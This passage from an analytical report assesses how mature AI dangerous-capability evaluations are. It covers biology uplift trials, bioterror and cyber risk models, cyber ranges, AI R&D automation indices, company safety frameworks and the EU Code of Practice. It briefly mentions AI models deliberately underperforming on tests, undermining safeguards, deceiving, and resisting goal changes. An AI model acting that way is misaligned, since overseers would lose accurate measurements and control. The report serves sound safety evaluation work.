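Hong and colleagues analysed all five tasks together to recover some precision. Their statistical model estimates the effect on each task from both that task's results and the pattern across the others, and it allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps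 at all.

For the core sequence, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. So few people finished the sequence that the estimate relies heavily on the other results, which were more favorable to AI. That reliance is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree with different laboratory tasks, but the trouble with cloning suggests that it may not. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates, which is somewhat reassuring. The 1.42 is best treated as a reason to expect a modest benefit and a starting point for planning the next trial.

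Counting intermediate steps also yields more information from each participant. Even if most participants fail, recording where they failed can show whether AI helped them get further. But the score then measures progress rather than completion, so evaluators have to argue that people who get further in eight weeks would eventually finish.

### Good designs and outdated results

A randomised laboratory trial should rank high on any maturity scale for novice uplift, because it tests people on real tasks and shows how much the AI itself contributed. Active Site's trial is a good example of the method, but a rater should not use it to decide whether a current model doubles novices' success. It was too small to answer that question even in 2025, and the models have changed since.

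Four leading models came out while the trial was running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the participants' conversations with AI. The analysis found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, for instance about which DNA fragments to use. Newer models may therefore have removed one obstacle, but more novices might not succeed, since they would still have to follow the advice at the bench. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

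METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using question sets and other quick tests on models released in between. Each trial would show whether the quick tests still predicted how real novices perform. Once a trial has participants, adding another model is fairly easy, so one trial could cover several companies' models. Trials of expert users would be harder to arrange, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

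The proposal also depends on companies being able to correct a mistake. If a trial reveals a danger in a model that a company runs on its own computers, the company can tighten the safeguards. It cannot do so once people have downloaded the model, so the trial of a downloadable model would have to come before its release.

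## Turning test results into estimates of harm

A trial measures how often people succeed at a task, whereas risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. If AI help raised novices' success in the laboratory by ten percentage points, a government still wouldn't know how many more outbreaks to expect. That also depends on how many people would try, what would stop them outside the laboratory, and how far a released virus would spread. The trial's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty about these factors.

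To estimate risk, an analyst first converts the score into an attacker's chance of success in real conditions. Multiplying that chance by the number of attempts gives the frequency of successful attacks, and multiplying again by the damage from each attack gives the expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The EU's code of practice calls on developers of the most advanced AI models to do this kind of modelling with "state of the art" methods, but does not define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on what the state of the art is. Two attempts from 2025 show what an estimate involves.

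### Lone attackers and epidemics

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research nonprofit GovAI, estimated how much future AI could raise the risk that a lone attacker or a group of up to five starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six factors, with separate values for three groups of people. The values below are those without new AI help, with 90% ranges in brackets.

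| Factor | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 [40,000–400,000] | 20 million [10–40 million] | 200 million [100–400 million] |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% [5–50%] | 1% [0.1–4%] | 0.05% [0.005–0.2%] |
| Share of those who would overcome real-world obstacles | 65% [40–100%] | 26% [10–70%] | 26% [10–70%] |
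| Number who would try, per million per year | 0.3 [0.03–3] | 0.03 [0.003–0.3] | 0.01 [0.003–0.3] |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% [10–40%] | same | same |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million [0.1–10 million] | same | same |

Multiplying the first three rows gives roughly 100,000 people who could carry out such an attack. Applying the next two rows gives about a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic.

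The evidence behind the rows varies greatly. Degree statistics and wealth surveys support the first row. An earlier expert panel put PhDs' chance of laboratory success at 55–75%, a newer survey implied about 11%, and a rough comparison with error rates in other technical work gave 13%. Righetti settled on 20%. Estimates of how many people would try also came from several sources. Known terrorist interest in biological agents suggested about 0.01 per million science graduates per year, plots to assassinate US presidents suggested 0.1 per million people, and survey answers for graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100.

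Righetti then changed the inputs to represent a future AI system that passes two tests. In a three-month randomised trial, the system must raise by ten percentage points the share of graduates who complete the whole process of making an influenza virus. In another trial, judges must give graduates' AI-assisted attack plans an average score of 7 out of 9. Active Site's confidence interval excludes a ten-point gain for mid-2025 models, but it covers separate tasks rather than a whole process.

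A Monte Carlo simulation drew random values from the ranges 100,000 times to produce a distribution of results. In the table below, 5% of results fall below the first figure in each cell, half below the second and 95% below the third. Death figures are yearly averages, so a 1% annual chance of a million deaths counts as 10,000 deaths a year.

| Result | Righetti (5th, 50th, 95th percentile) | Reviewers' medians for the same percentiles |
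|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, without new AI help | 0.02%, 0.15%, 1.4% | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% |
| The same, with AI that passes both tests | 0.15%, 1.0%, 13% | 0.1%, 0.6%, 3.3% |
| Deaths per year, without new AI help | 146, 2,000, 35,000 | 100, 2,000, 68,000 |
| The same, with AI that passes both tests | 1,200, 14,000, 305,000 | 550, 8,000, 250,000 |

If AI also helped discover dangerous new viruses, Righetti's median would rise to about 52,000 deaths a year.

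Only about a third of the increase in the chance of an epidemic comes from the laboratory result. Raising only graduates' success rate, from 1% to 11%, would lift the annual chance from 0.15% to about 0.47%. The rest comes from assuming that AI would also double PhDs' success rate, raise other people's to 1%, and double the share of graduates and others who try. These assumptions are plausible, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work, but neither test measures them. Passing the test of attack plans doesn't change any number in the estimate. Righetti assumed that AI's help with real-world obstacles would roughly cancel out the lower natural ability of the additional people.

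Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft, gave their own ranges for each factor, and then gave overall estimates, which could differ from what the model implied. Their medians were close to Righetti's, but they had seen Righetti's figures first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. Their ranges also widened at later steps in the model, from about a factor of 10 for the number of people to a factor of 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

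The medians differ more on how many deaths AI would add. Righetti's figures imply 12,000 more a year and the reviewers' imply 6,000. The median for the six experts alone rose from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase of only 2,000. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but a sixfold gap between 2,000 and 12,000 matters to a government deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

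Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Attackers range from amateurs to the top-priority operations of states. For each scenario, the model multiplies frequency, probability and harm, with frequency split into two factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

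Splitting the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and how often each one attacks shows whether AI creates new attackers or lets existing ones attack more often. An attack has to get through several steps, so its chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. To link these estimates to test scores, experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Nine experts made these estimates for one scenario, in two rounds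 with a discussion in between. To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated damage. AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks would raise it much further. All four factors contributed to the increase. In the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

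The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI. The simulated experts matched the humans fairly well on probabilities, but often gave lower quantities and narrower ranges. Nobody has yet compared either set of estimates with records of real attacks, so the narrower ranges do not show that the simulated experts knew more.

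The model also assumes that its factors are independent and that defences stay the same. In practice, profitable attacks would attract more attackers, and victims would spend more on defence, so the true damage could be higher or lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

### Estimates from thin data

Probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind both models, comes from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can divide a system into components and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this works poorly for AI because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and because new training or a new setting can change its behaviour.

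Their framework therefore uses bands instead of exact probabilities. An assessor might put a harm's likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in 100 a year, and also choose a band for its severity. To choose these bands, the assessor divides a scenario into steps, compares them with reference examples, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement. The assessor also traces paths forward from the system's capabilities and backward from the harm, because either direction alone may miss a route. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

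Bands prevent false precision, such as reporting 0.15% when the evidence cannot distinguish 0.1% from 1%. But an assessor who lacks evidence can still choose the wrong band. Multiplying bands also widens them. If three factors each have a tenfold band, their product has a thousandfold band.

Another method narrows the range from both ends. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes how the cryptographer Martin Hellman used it to estimate the chance of nuclear war. He started with 1% per day, which was clearly too high, and one in a million per year, which was clearly too low. He then moved both limits inward by factors of ten until he could no longer easily dismiss the values between them. He arrived at about 1% per year, to within an order of magnitude. The method has had little testing, and two people could easily disagree about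 which values to dismiss.

### How uncertainty grows from score to harm

In this invented example, an analyst estimates the damage from attackers who use an AI agent to break into small companies' networks.

| Factor | Middle value | 90% range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 50% | 45% to 55% | 1.2 |
| Real success rate as a fraction of the score | 0.1 | 0.025 to 0.4 | 16 |
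| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 | 100 |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $50,000 to $200,000 | 4 |

The middle values multiply to $5 million a year. Multiplying all the low ends gives about $56,000, and all the high ends $440 million, but four independent factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme together. If each factor follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value), the width of the result is

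W = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²)

where each w is the base-10 logarithm of the last column. The four widths are 0.09, 1.20, 2.00 and 0.60, so W is 2.41, and the high end of the result is about 260 times the low end. Squaring makes the widest factor count most.

| What the analyst learns | 90% range for annual damage |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | $0.31 million to $80 million |
| The exact benchmark score | $0.31 million to $80 million |
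| The exact damage per success | $0.34 million to $74 million |
| Real success to within a factor of two either way | $0.41 million to $61 million |
| Attempts to within a factor of two either way | $0.91 million to $27 million |

The analyst would therefore learn almost nothing more about harm by running the benchmark thousands more times. More realistic tests would help somewhat, because they would show how benchmark scores relate to real success. But most of the uncertainty comes from the number of attempts, which no test of the AI agent measures. The US National Nuclear Security Administration gave the National Academies a similar reason for splitting the risk of nuclear terrorism into stages: it can then direct resources to the stage it understands least.

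A wide range does not always mean poor evidence, though. Righetti gives a hundredfold range both for deaths in an epidemic and for the number of people who would try to cause one. Natural epidemics vary enormously in size, so further research might narrow the range for deaths very little. The range for the number of people mostly reflects ignorance, which intelligence agencies might be able to reduce.

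The analyst should also report the mean. In the example it is about $21 million, four times the median, because rare, very large losses raise it. Righetti calls the central estimates of 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths", but they appear to be medians. If the simulated results are roughly log-normal, the means would be about 8,000 and 58,000. AI would then add about 50,000 deaths a year on average, rather than the 12,000 in the headline.

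### Guesses that others can check

Many of the inputs to these models are expert guesses, and multiplying them produces another guess. Rae and colleagues' doubts about quantitative risk assessment apply more strongly here, because the people being modelled have rarely or never done what the model describes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may also give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. A reader who sees "0.15%" may not realise how much the figure depends on expert opinion.

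The structure of a model is also a judgement. Experts may agree about each narrow question and still disagree about the total, because they think the model leaves out something important, such as how defenders would respond. The final figure then reflects the organisers' view of how the factors fit together. Asking experts directly for the total would let them account for what the model omits, but would not show which factor they disagreed about.

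The main argument for stating numbers is that other people can check, compare and revise them. In Righetti's report, for example, the summary table describes the third factor as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation treats it as the share who succeed. Elsewhere, the text's final figure for novices is 50%, while the table beside it uses 26%. Readers can find these errors and see that they matter little compared with the other uncertainties, which they could not have done if the report had given only a verdict of "moderate risk". Comparing estimates also revealed the sixfold gap over how many deaths AI would add.

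Analysts can treat an expert's estimate as a degree of belief and update it by Bayes' rule when a new result arrives. The 6.6% success rate of Active Site's internet group might lead Righetti to raise the 1% estimate for graduates, but someone would first have to judge how much lower the success rate would be in a real project. There may never be useful public evidence on how many people would try.

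Nuclear power offers some support for starting with poor numbers. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 calculated the chance of a severe accident from the chances of smaller failures. Its numbers drew heavy criticism, and the US nuclear regulator rejected part of it in 1979. But the study also found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic ones regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, followed that pattern. This is a good reason to write down how a harm could happen, but a weaker reason to trust the overall risk estimate. Analysts of AI-enabled terrorism also have nothing comparable to the records of component failures that reactor analysts could use.

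The defence holds when the estimates are used to compare scenarios or decide what to study next. It does not justify a rule that permits a model's release whenever the estimate is below, say, 1,000 deaths a year, because the ranges are so wide that two careful analysts could reach opposite decisions from the same test result.

### Where a risk estimate belongs

Risk estimates should be rated on their own scale. If a risk estimate were the top level of a scale for tests, an excellent laboratory trial could not reach that level until somebody found out how many people want to cause an epidemic. Risk estimates can also be made before tests have matured. Murray and colleagues based theirs partly on Cybench, which Kwa used as his example of level 4.

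The test's own rating should still cover the first step of the calculation, from score to real success, because that step concerns validity. The scale for risk estimates should cover the number of attempts, the damage per success, and how the risk model combines its factors. A company could then cite both ratings in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) expects safety cases to draw on risk models in this way.

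The scale for risk estimates should rate the evidence for each factor and whether anyone has compared the model's output with real events. It should not reward narrow ranges, since the simulated cybersecurity experts gave narrow ranges without having better evidence. Learning more can also make an estimate less certain, as the National Academies point out, for instance when analysts discover another way a system could fail.

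## Rating current evaluations and deciding what they can support

Kwa's draft leaves enough open that two people can rate the same test differently. The procedure below settles the main choices in advance. The procedure and ratings that follow are the author's own unless attributed to Kwa, and no testing body has endorsed them.

1. Name the decision and who will take it. "Should the company release this model without extra safeguards against network attacks?" is a decision. "Is the model dangerous?" is not.
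2. Name the capability, and the threat model that makes it matter.
3. List the evidence, with the model version, the date, the number of attempts, who ran the test and what access they had.
4. Apply the gates in order from level 1, and stop at the first one the test fails. Its level is the last gate it passed.
5. Report the level together with any dissent, and say what evidence would settle the disagreement.
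6. Ask separately whether the test is adequate for the decision, once for a positive result and once for a negative one.

| Gate | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| 1 | Does a stated argument connect the capability to severe harm? |
| 2 | Could two people apply the definition separately and agree, for today's models and for far stronger ones? |
| 3 | Has anybody observed the behaviour, or every part of it? |
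| 4 | Is there a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule? |
| 5 | Do the tasks resemble the steps in the threat model, leave room above the best human experts, and come with a method that others could repeat? |

Gates 6 to 9 keep Kwa's wording, and none of the evaluations rated below reaches them.

The decision comes first because it determines which evidence to list. Where a rater should look for faults depends on the kind of evidence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparisons between models depend on using the same settings for each model, tests of a single bottleneck depend on experts having picked the right bottleneck, and threat simulations depend on a realistic scenario.

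### Two cyber evaluations

Suppose a company must decide whether to release a model without extra safeguards against automated attacks on other companies' networks. The relevant dangerous capability is taking over such a network without human help.

Cybench, the benchmark that Kwa placed at level 4, consists of 40 exercises from four hacking competitions. Each exercise requires the model to exploit a weakness in a program or a cipher to recover a hidden string of text. The fastest human team's time on each exercise, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours, provides a human baseline. Cybench passes the first four gates but fails the fifth for two reasons. Its exercises are separate puzzles, whereas a real intrusion requires many connected steps. Human teams have also solved every exercise, so the benchmark can't measure ability beyond that of the best people. The author therefore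 rates it 4, as Kwa did.

The UK AI Security Institute built something closer to an attack, a simulated company network in which a model must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all the steps in three of ten attempts, and in May that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model had done so in six of ten.

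Ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% for six in ten. If both versions had a success rate near 45%, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about a quarter of the time. The May result is therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better. The Institute would need about 80 attempts to estimate a success rate near 30% to within ten percentage points.

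Whether that precision matters depends on the question. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, recommends running tasks of increasing difficulty and reporting the difficulty at which a model's success rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10%. Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information but says decisions often need one. At a 10% threshold, the April result is not quite convincing because its interval includes lower rates, but the May result is convincing. For a company that only wants to know whether the model can do the task at all, the first completed run was enough.

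The range lacks the live defenders and defensive software that a real intruder would face, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The testers also give the model access to the network at the start and tell it to attack. The Institute therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. The range is also a single network, so even a thousand runs would not show how the model does on a different one.

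The range passes four gates, and arguably part of the fifth, since its steps follow the order of an attack. But human experts could finish it, and a model that already finishes most of its attempts has little room to improve its score. Outsiders would also need the network itself to repeat the test, and publishing it would let developers train models on it. The author rates the range 4. Someone who disagrees could rate it 5 by counting speed as well as completion, since a model that finishes in one hour would then outscore one that finishes in ten.

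So the two tests have the same level, although the range is much better evidence for this decision. That difference appears at the last step of the procedure.

| Test | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Not adequate: solving puzzles does not show that a model can take over a network | Some reassurance, if the model fails even the easy exercises after good elicitation |
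| UK range | Adequate for weakly defended networks, not for well-defended ones | Not adequate without strong elicitation, a check for deliberate underperformance and many more attempts |

Irregular gives another reason why failure is harder to interpret. An attacker can usually carry out the attack described in a threat model with any of several combinations of capabilities. Testers can show that a model is dangerous by finding that it has one of these combinations, but to rule out the danger they have to show that it has none of them.

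### Measuring automated AI research

AI research lacks the clear end point that cyber testers' tasks have, and the company doing the research usually knows the most about how far AI has automated it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present: at AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development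 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged the automation levels.

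Anthropic's own models therefore made the ratings. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Rating errors could change the headline figure considerably because at least 64% of the work is at AL3, just below the level that counts as Claude leading. If the judge had moved a tenth of that work up one level, the figure would have been 32% instead of 26%. Anthropic could measure the judge's agreement with people by having them rate a sample of tasks without seeing the model's ratings, and reporting kappa. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its staff, and they may be suitable raters.

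Even a perfectly rated index would not measure speedup. Suppose the 26% referred to working time, and Claude reduced the time for that part to zero while everything else took as long as before. Work would then go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be lower, because supervising takes time, or higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. Kwa's *Benchmark Readiness Level* lists the share of code that AIs write separately from the uplift they give to research.

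The author rates the index at level 3 as a measure of how much work AI leads. It fails gate 4 because its tasks come from one company's records from one month, and another company could not run them. A stricter rater would stop at level 1, because gate 2 requires a definition that works for far stronger models, but the index reaches its maximum once AI does all the work by itself and cannot register further acceleration.

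METR tried to measure the acceleration by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing researchers between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work on AI probably caused most of the speedup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

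Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR explains in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of its summary, that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, arguing that revealing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. This defence is reasonable, but outsiders still cannot repeat the analysis.

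The investigation improved assurance more than it improved the method, because an independent group saw the data. The author rates the measurement of speedup at level 3, one level above where Kwa placed it in 2025, because a first serious estimate now exists. Anyone who thinks researchers still haven't settled on a definition would rate it at level 1.

### The ratings side by side

The biology evidence fits the maturity scale less well than the cyber evidence does. The Virology Capabilities Test can measure performance above expert level, but its written questions do not resemble laboratory work. Active Site's trial does test laboratory work, but it measures how many novices succeed, so the idea of a "superhuman range" barely applies.

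| Evaluation | Author's level | Dissent | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 4 | None; Kwa's level is the same | Screening out weak models |
| UK cyber range | 4 | 5, if speed counts | Ruling in attacks on weakly defended networks |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 4 | 5, if written troubleshooting is close enough to bench work | Some reassurance from a low score after good elicitation |
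| Active Site's trial | 4 | 5, if the rater waives the superhuman range | Ruling out a fivefold gain for novices with mid-2025 models |
| Anthropic's index | 3 | 1, because it has a ceiling | Tracking how far AI leads one company's work |
| METR's speedup estimate | 3 | 1, if the definition is unsettled | Starting a review, but not fixing the exact speedup |

Four of the six evaluations are rated 4, but each of those four supports a different conclusion. Someone deciding on a release would therefore learn more from the last column than from the second.

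An evaluation can also be inadequate because of a detail that no readiness level covers. In the version of OpenAI's safety policy that METR reviewed in December 2025, one biological threshold concerns how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Active Site compared its AI group with people who had the internet of 2025. Even with ten times as many participants, its trial would have made a somewhat different comparison from the policy's.

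### Decisions taken before the tests were ready

Companies have adopted safety policies before mature tests are available. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve AI developers with published policies for severe risks, nine of which set capability thresholds. Most describe the thresholds in words. Microsoft explains that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while understanding of these risks is still at an early stage, whereas xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' policies against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but a high score would not raise the maturity level of any test discussed above, because a careful policy can still rely on poor tests.

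The best-known precautionary decision came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy then in force required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the capability, as it had done for earlier models.

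The company's test results alone would not have required that decision. In the planning trial that Ho and Berg criticised, people with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, which was half the threshold for concern. But Anthropic required evidence that the capability was absent, so the limitations of its tests counted in favour of safeguards. The word "clearly" is a weakness in this approach because the company itself decides when doubt is large enough to matter, and it had cleared its earlier models with tests that were no more mature.

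OpenAI instead uses measurability to help decide which risks get formal thresholds. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets them only for "tracked" categories, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with earlier technology, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for severe harm. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards did not meet the criteria, so OpenAI made them research categories, for which it works on threat models and better evaluations.

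This condition is reasonable, since staff can't act on a threshold that nobody can measure. But it means that a danger can have no formal threshold because its tests are immature. Under Anthropic's reasoning for Opus 4, a weak test led to more safeguards, while in OpenAI's framework it can lead to a category with no required safeguards. In Kwa's terms, OpenAI wants something like level 4 or 5 before it sets a threshold.

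The tracked categories have two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at Critical creates a meaningful risk of an entirely new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In August it had said only that it could not rule this out. OpenAI still began releasing the model two days after the announcement, but restricted its most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers.

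To make the first announcement, OpenAI only needed to doubt that its tests could show the capability was absent. To make the second, it needed tests realistic enough to show that the capability was present, though not perfect elicitation. A company's finding that its own model is dangerous is also easier to believe than a finding that it is safe, because a finding of danger brings restrictions and a finding of safety removes them. This advantage in credibility is only partial, because declaring a model dangerously capable also advertises it.

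### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's rules apply to every company, so they cannot depend on one firm's view of its own tests. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. Developers may comply with the Act in other ways. The Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

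The Code contains no readiness levels, but its standard for a full evaluation covers much of the same ground.

| Requirement | What the Code's text includes |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results as accurate as possible within the test; large enough samples, statistical power and repeated runs are among the suggested ways to show it |
| External validity | Results that can stand in for behaviour outside the test; developers may show it by documenting how the test differs from real conditions |
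| Reproducibility | Consistent results from the same data, methods and conditions, shown for instance by an outside team's repetition |
| Elicitation | At least the state of the art, and at least what the relevant attackers could manage, with steps to limit deliberate underperformance |
| Resources | Enough time, computing power and access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards; 20 business days suit most evaluations |
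| Outside evaluators | Required unless the model is as safe as an accepted reference model, or the company searches early and finds nobody qualified |

By these standards, the UK range does well on elicitation and repeated runs, but it has no live defenders, a difference from real conditions that a developer should document. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what eight developers reported about elicitation alongside the Code's requirement.

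Under Measure 3.4 of the Code, developers estimate the probability and severity of harm, and these estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The examples include a score of "moderate" or "critical" and a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". Developers do not have to produce a figure for deaths per year like Righetti's.

Under Measure 4.1, developers set thresholds by defining tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Developers may use other criteria if tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the four risks the Code names: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

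This requirement is hard to meet for loss of control. The Code's description of that risk includes deception and resistance to having goals changed, and Kwa put misaligned goals at level 2, where researchers have a definition but no observations. OpenAI sets no thresholds for such risks until it can measure them, whereas a signatory of the Code has to write a measurable tier now. The requirement may push companies to develop better tests. It may also lead them to base the tier on something easy to count, such as a score on an existing benchmark, even if it barely tracks the danger.

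Under the Code, developers comparing a model with their criteria for acceptable risk must allow for weak evidence by adding a safety margin that accounts for poor elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. If a company cannot find a qualified outside evaluator, it must also consider the extra uncertainty. A less advanced method is acceptable if it conclusively rules out the risk, so a company does not need a laboratory trial for a model that cannot answer basic questions. The Code gives no formula for the margin, so two companies with the same immature test could add very different ones.

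### Presume the capability, or wait for better tests

When readiness is low, a company or regulator can presume that the model has the capability and apply safeguards until a good test shows otherwise, or it can proceed without safeguards until a good test shows danger. Anthropic took the first approach with Opus 4. OpenAI's research categories come close to the second, though the company may still apply safeguards without a threshold.

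Each rule leads to a different error. The presumption costs something whenever the capability is absent: filters block legitimate biologists, security work takes up staff time, and customers wait. Waiting costs something whenever the capability is present, and the harm may be severe and permanent. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, and the safeguards would prevent the harm, the presumption is cheaper on average when

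p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If a missed danger would do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the presumption leads to less expected harm whenever p is above about 2%. If it would do ten times as much, the threshold is about 9%.

In this invented example, experts give a model a 10% chance of having a capability before anyone tests it. A weak test finds the capability 60% of the time when it is present, and a strong test finds it 95% of the time. Both tests wrongly report it in 5% of models that lack it.

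| Evidence | Probability that the capability is present | Cheaper rule if a miss costs 50 times as much | Cheaper rule if a miss costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | Presume | Presume |
| Weak test finds nothing | 4.5% | Presume | Wait |
| Strong test finds nothing | 0.6% | Wait | Wait |
| Weak test finds the capability | 57% | Presume | Presume |

The weak test is therefore good enough for only one of the two decisions. The calculation also shows how much a better test is worth to the company in the more dangerous case, where a clean result from the strong test would let it drop the safeguards. Under the rule of waiting, the company would have little reason to pay for the strong test, because the result could only bring new restrictions.

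The case for waiting is that nearly any danger is possible before testing, so a regulator who presumed every imaginable one would never approve a model. False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, accepts that it is hard to regulate risks that do not yet exist, but argues that waiting for a rigorous understanding could mean waiting until the risk of catastrophe is too high. He points out that AI no longer has the stable limitations that once made some dangers easy to dismiss. His argument is strongest where capabilities improve faster than researchers can test them. A laboratory trial takes months, and companies release newer models before it ends.

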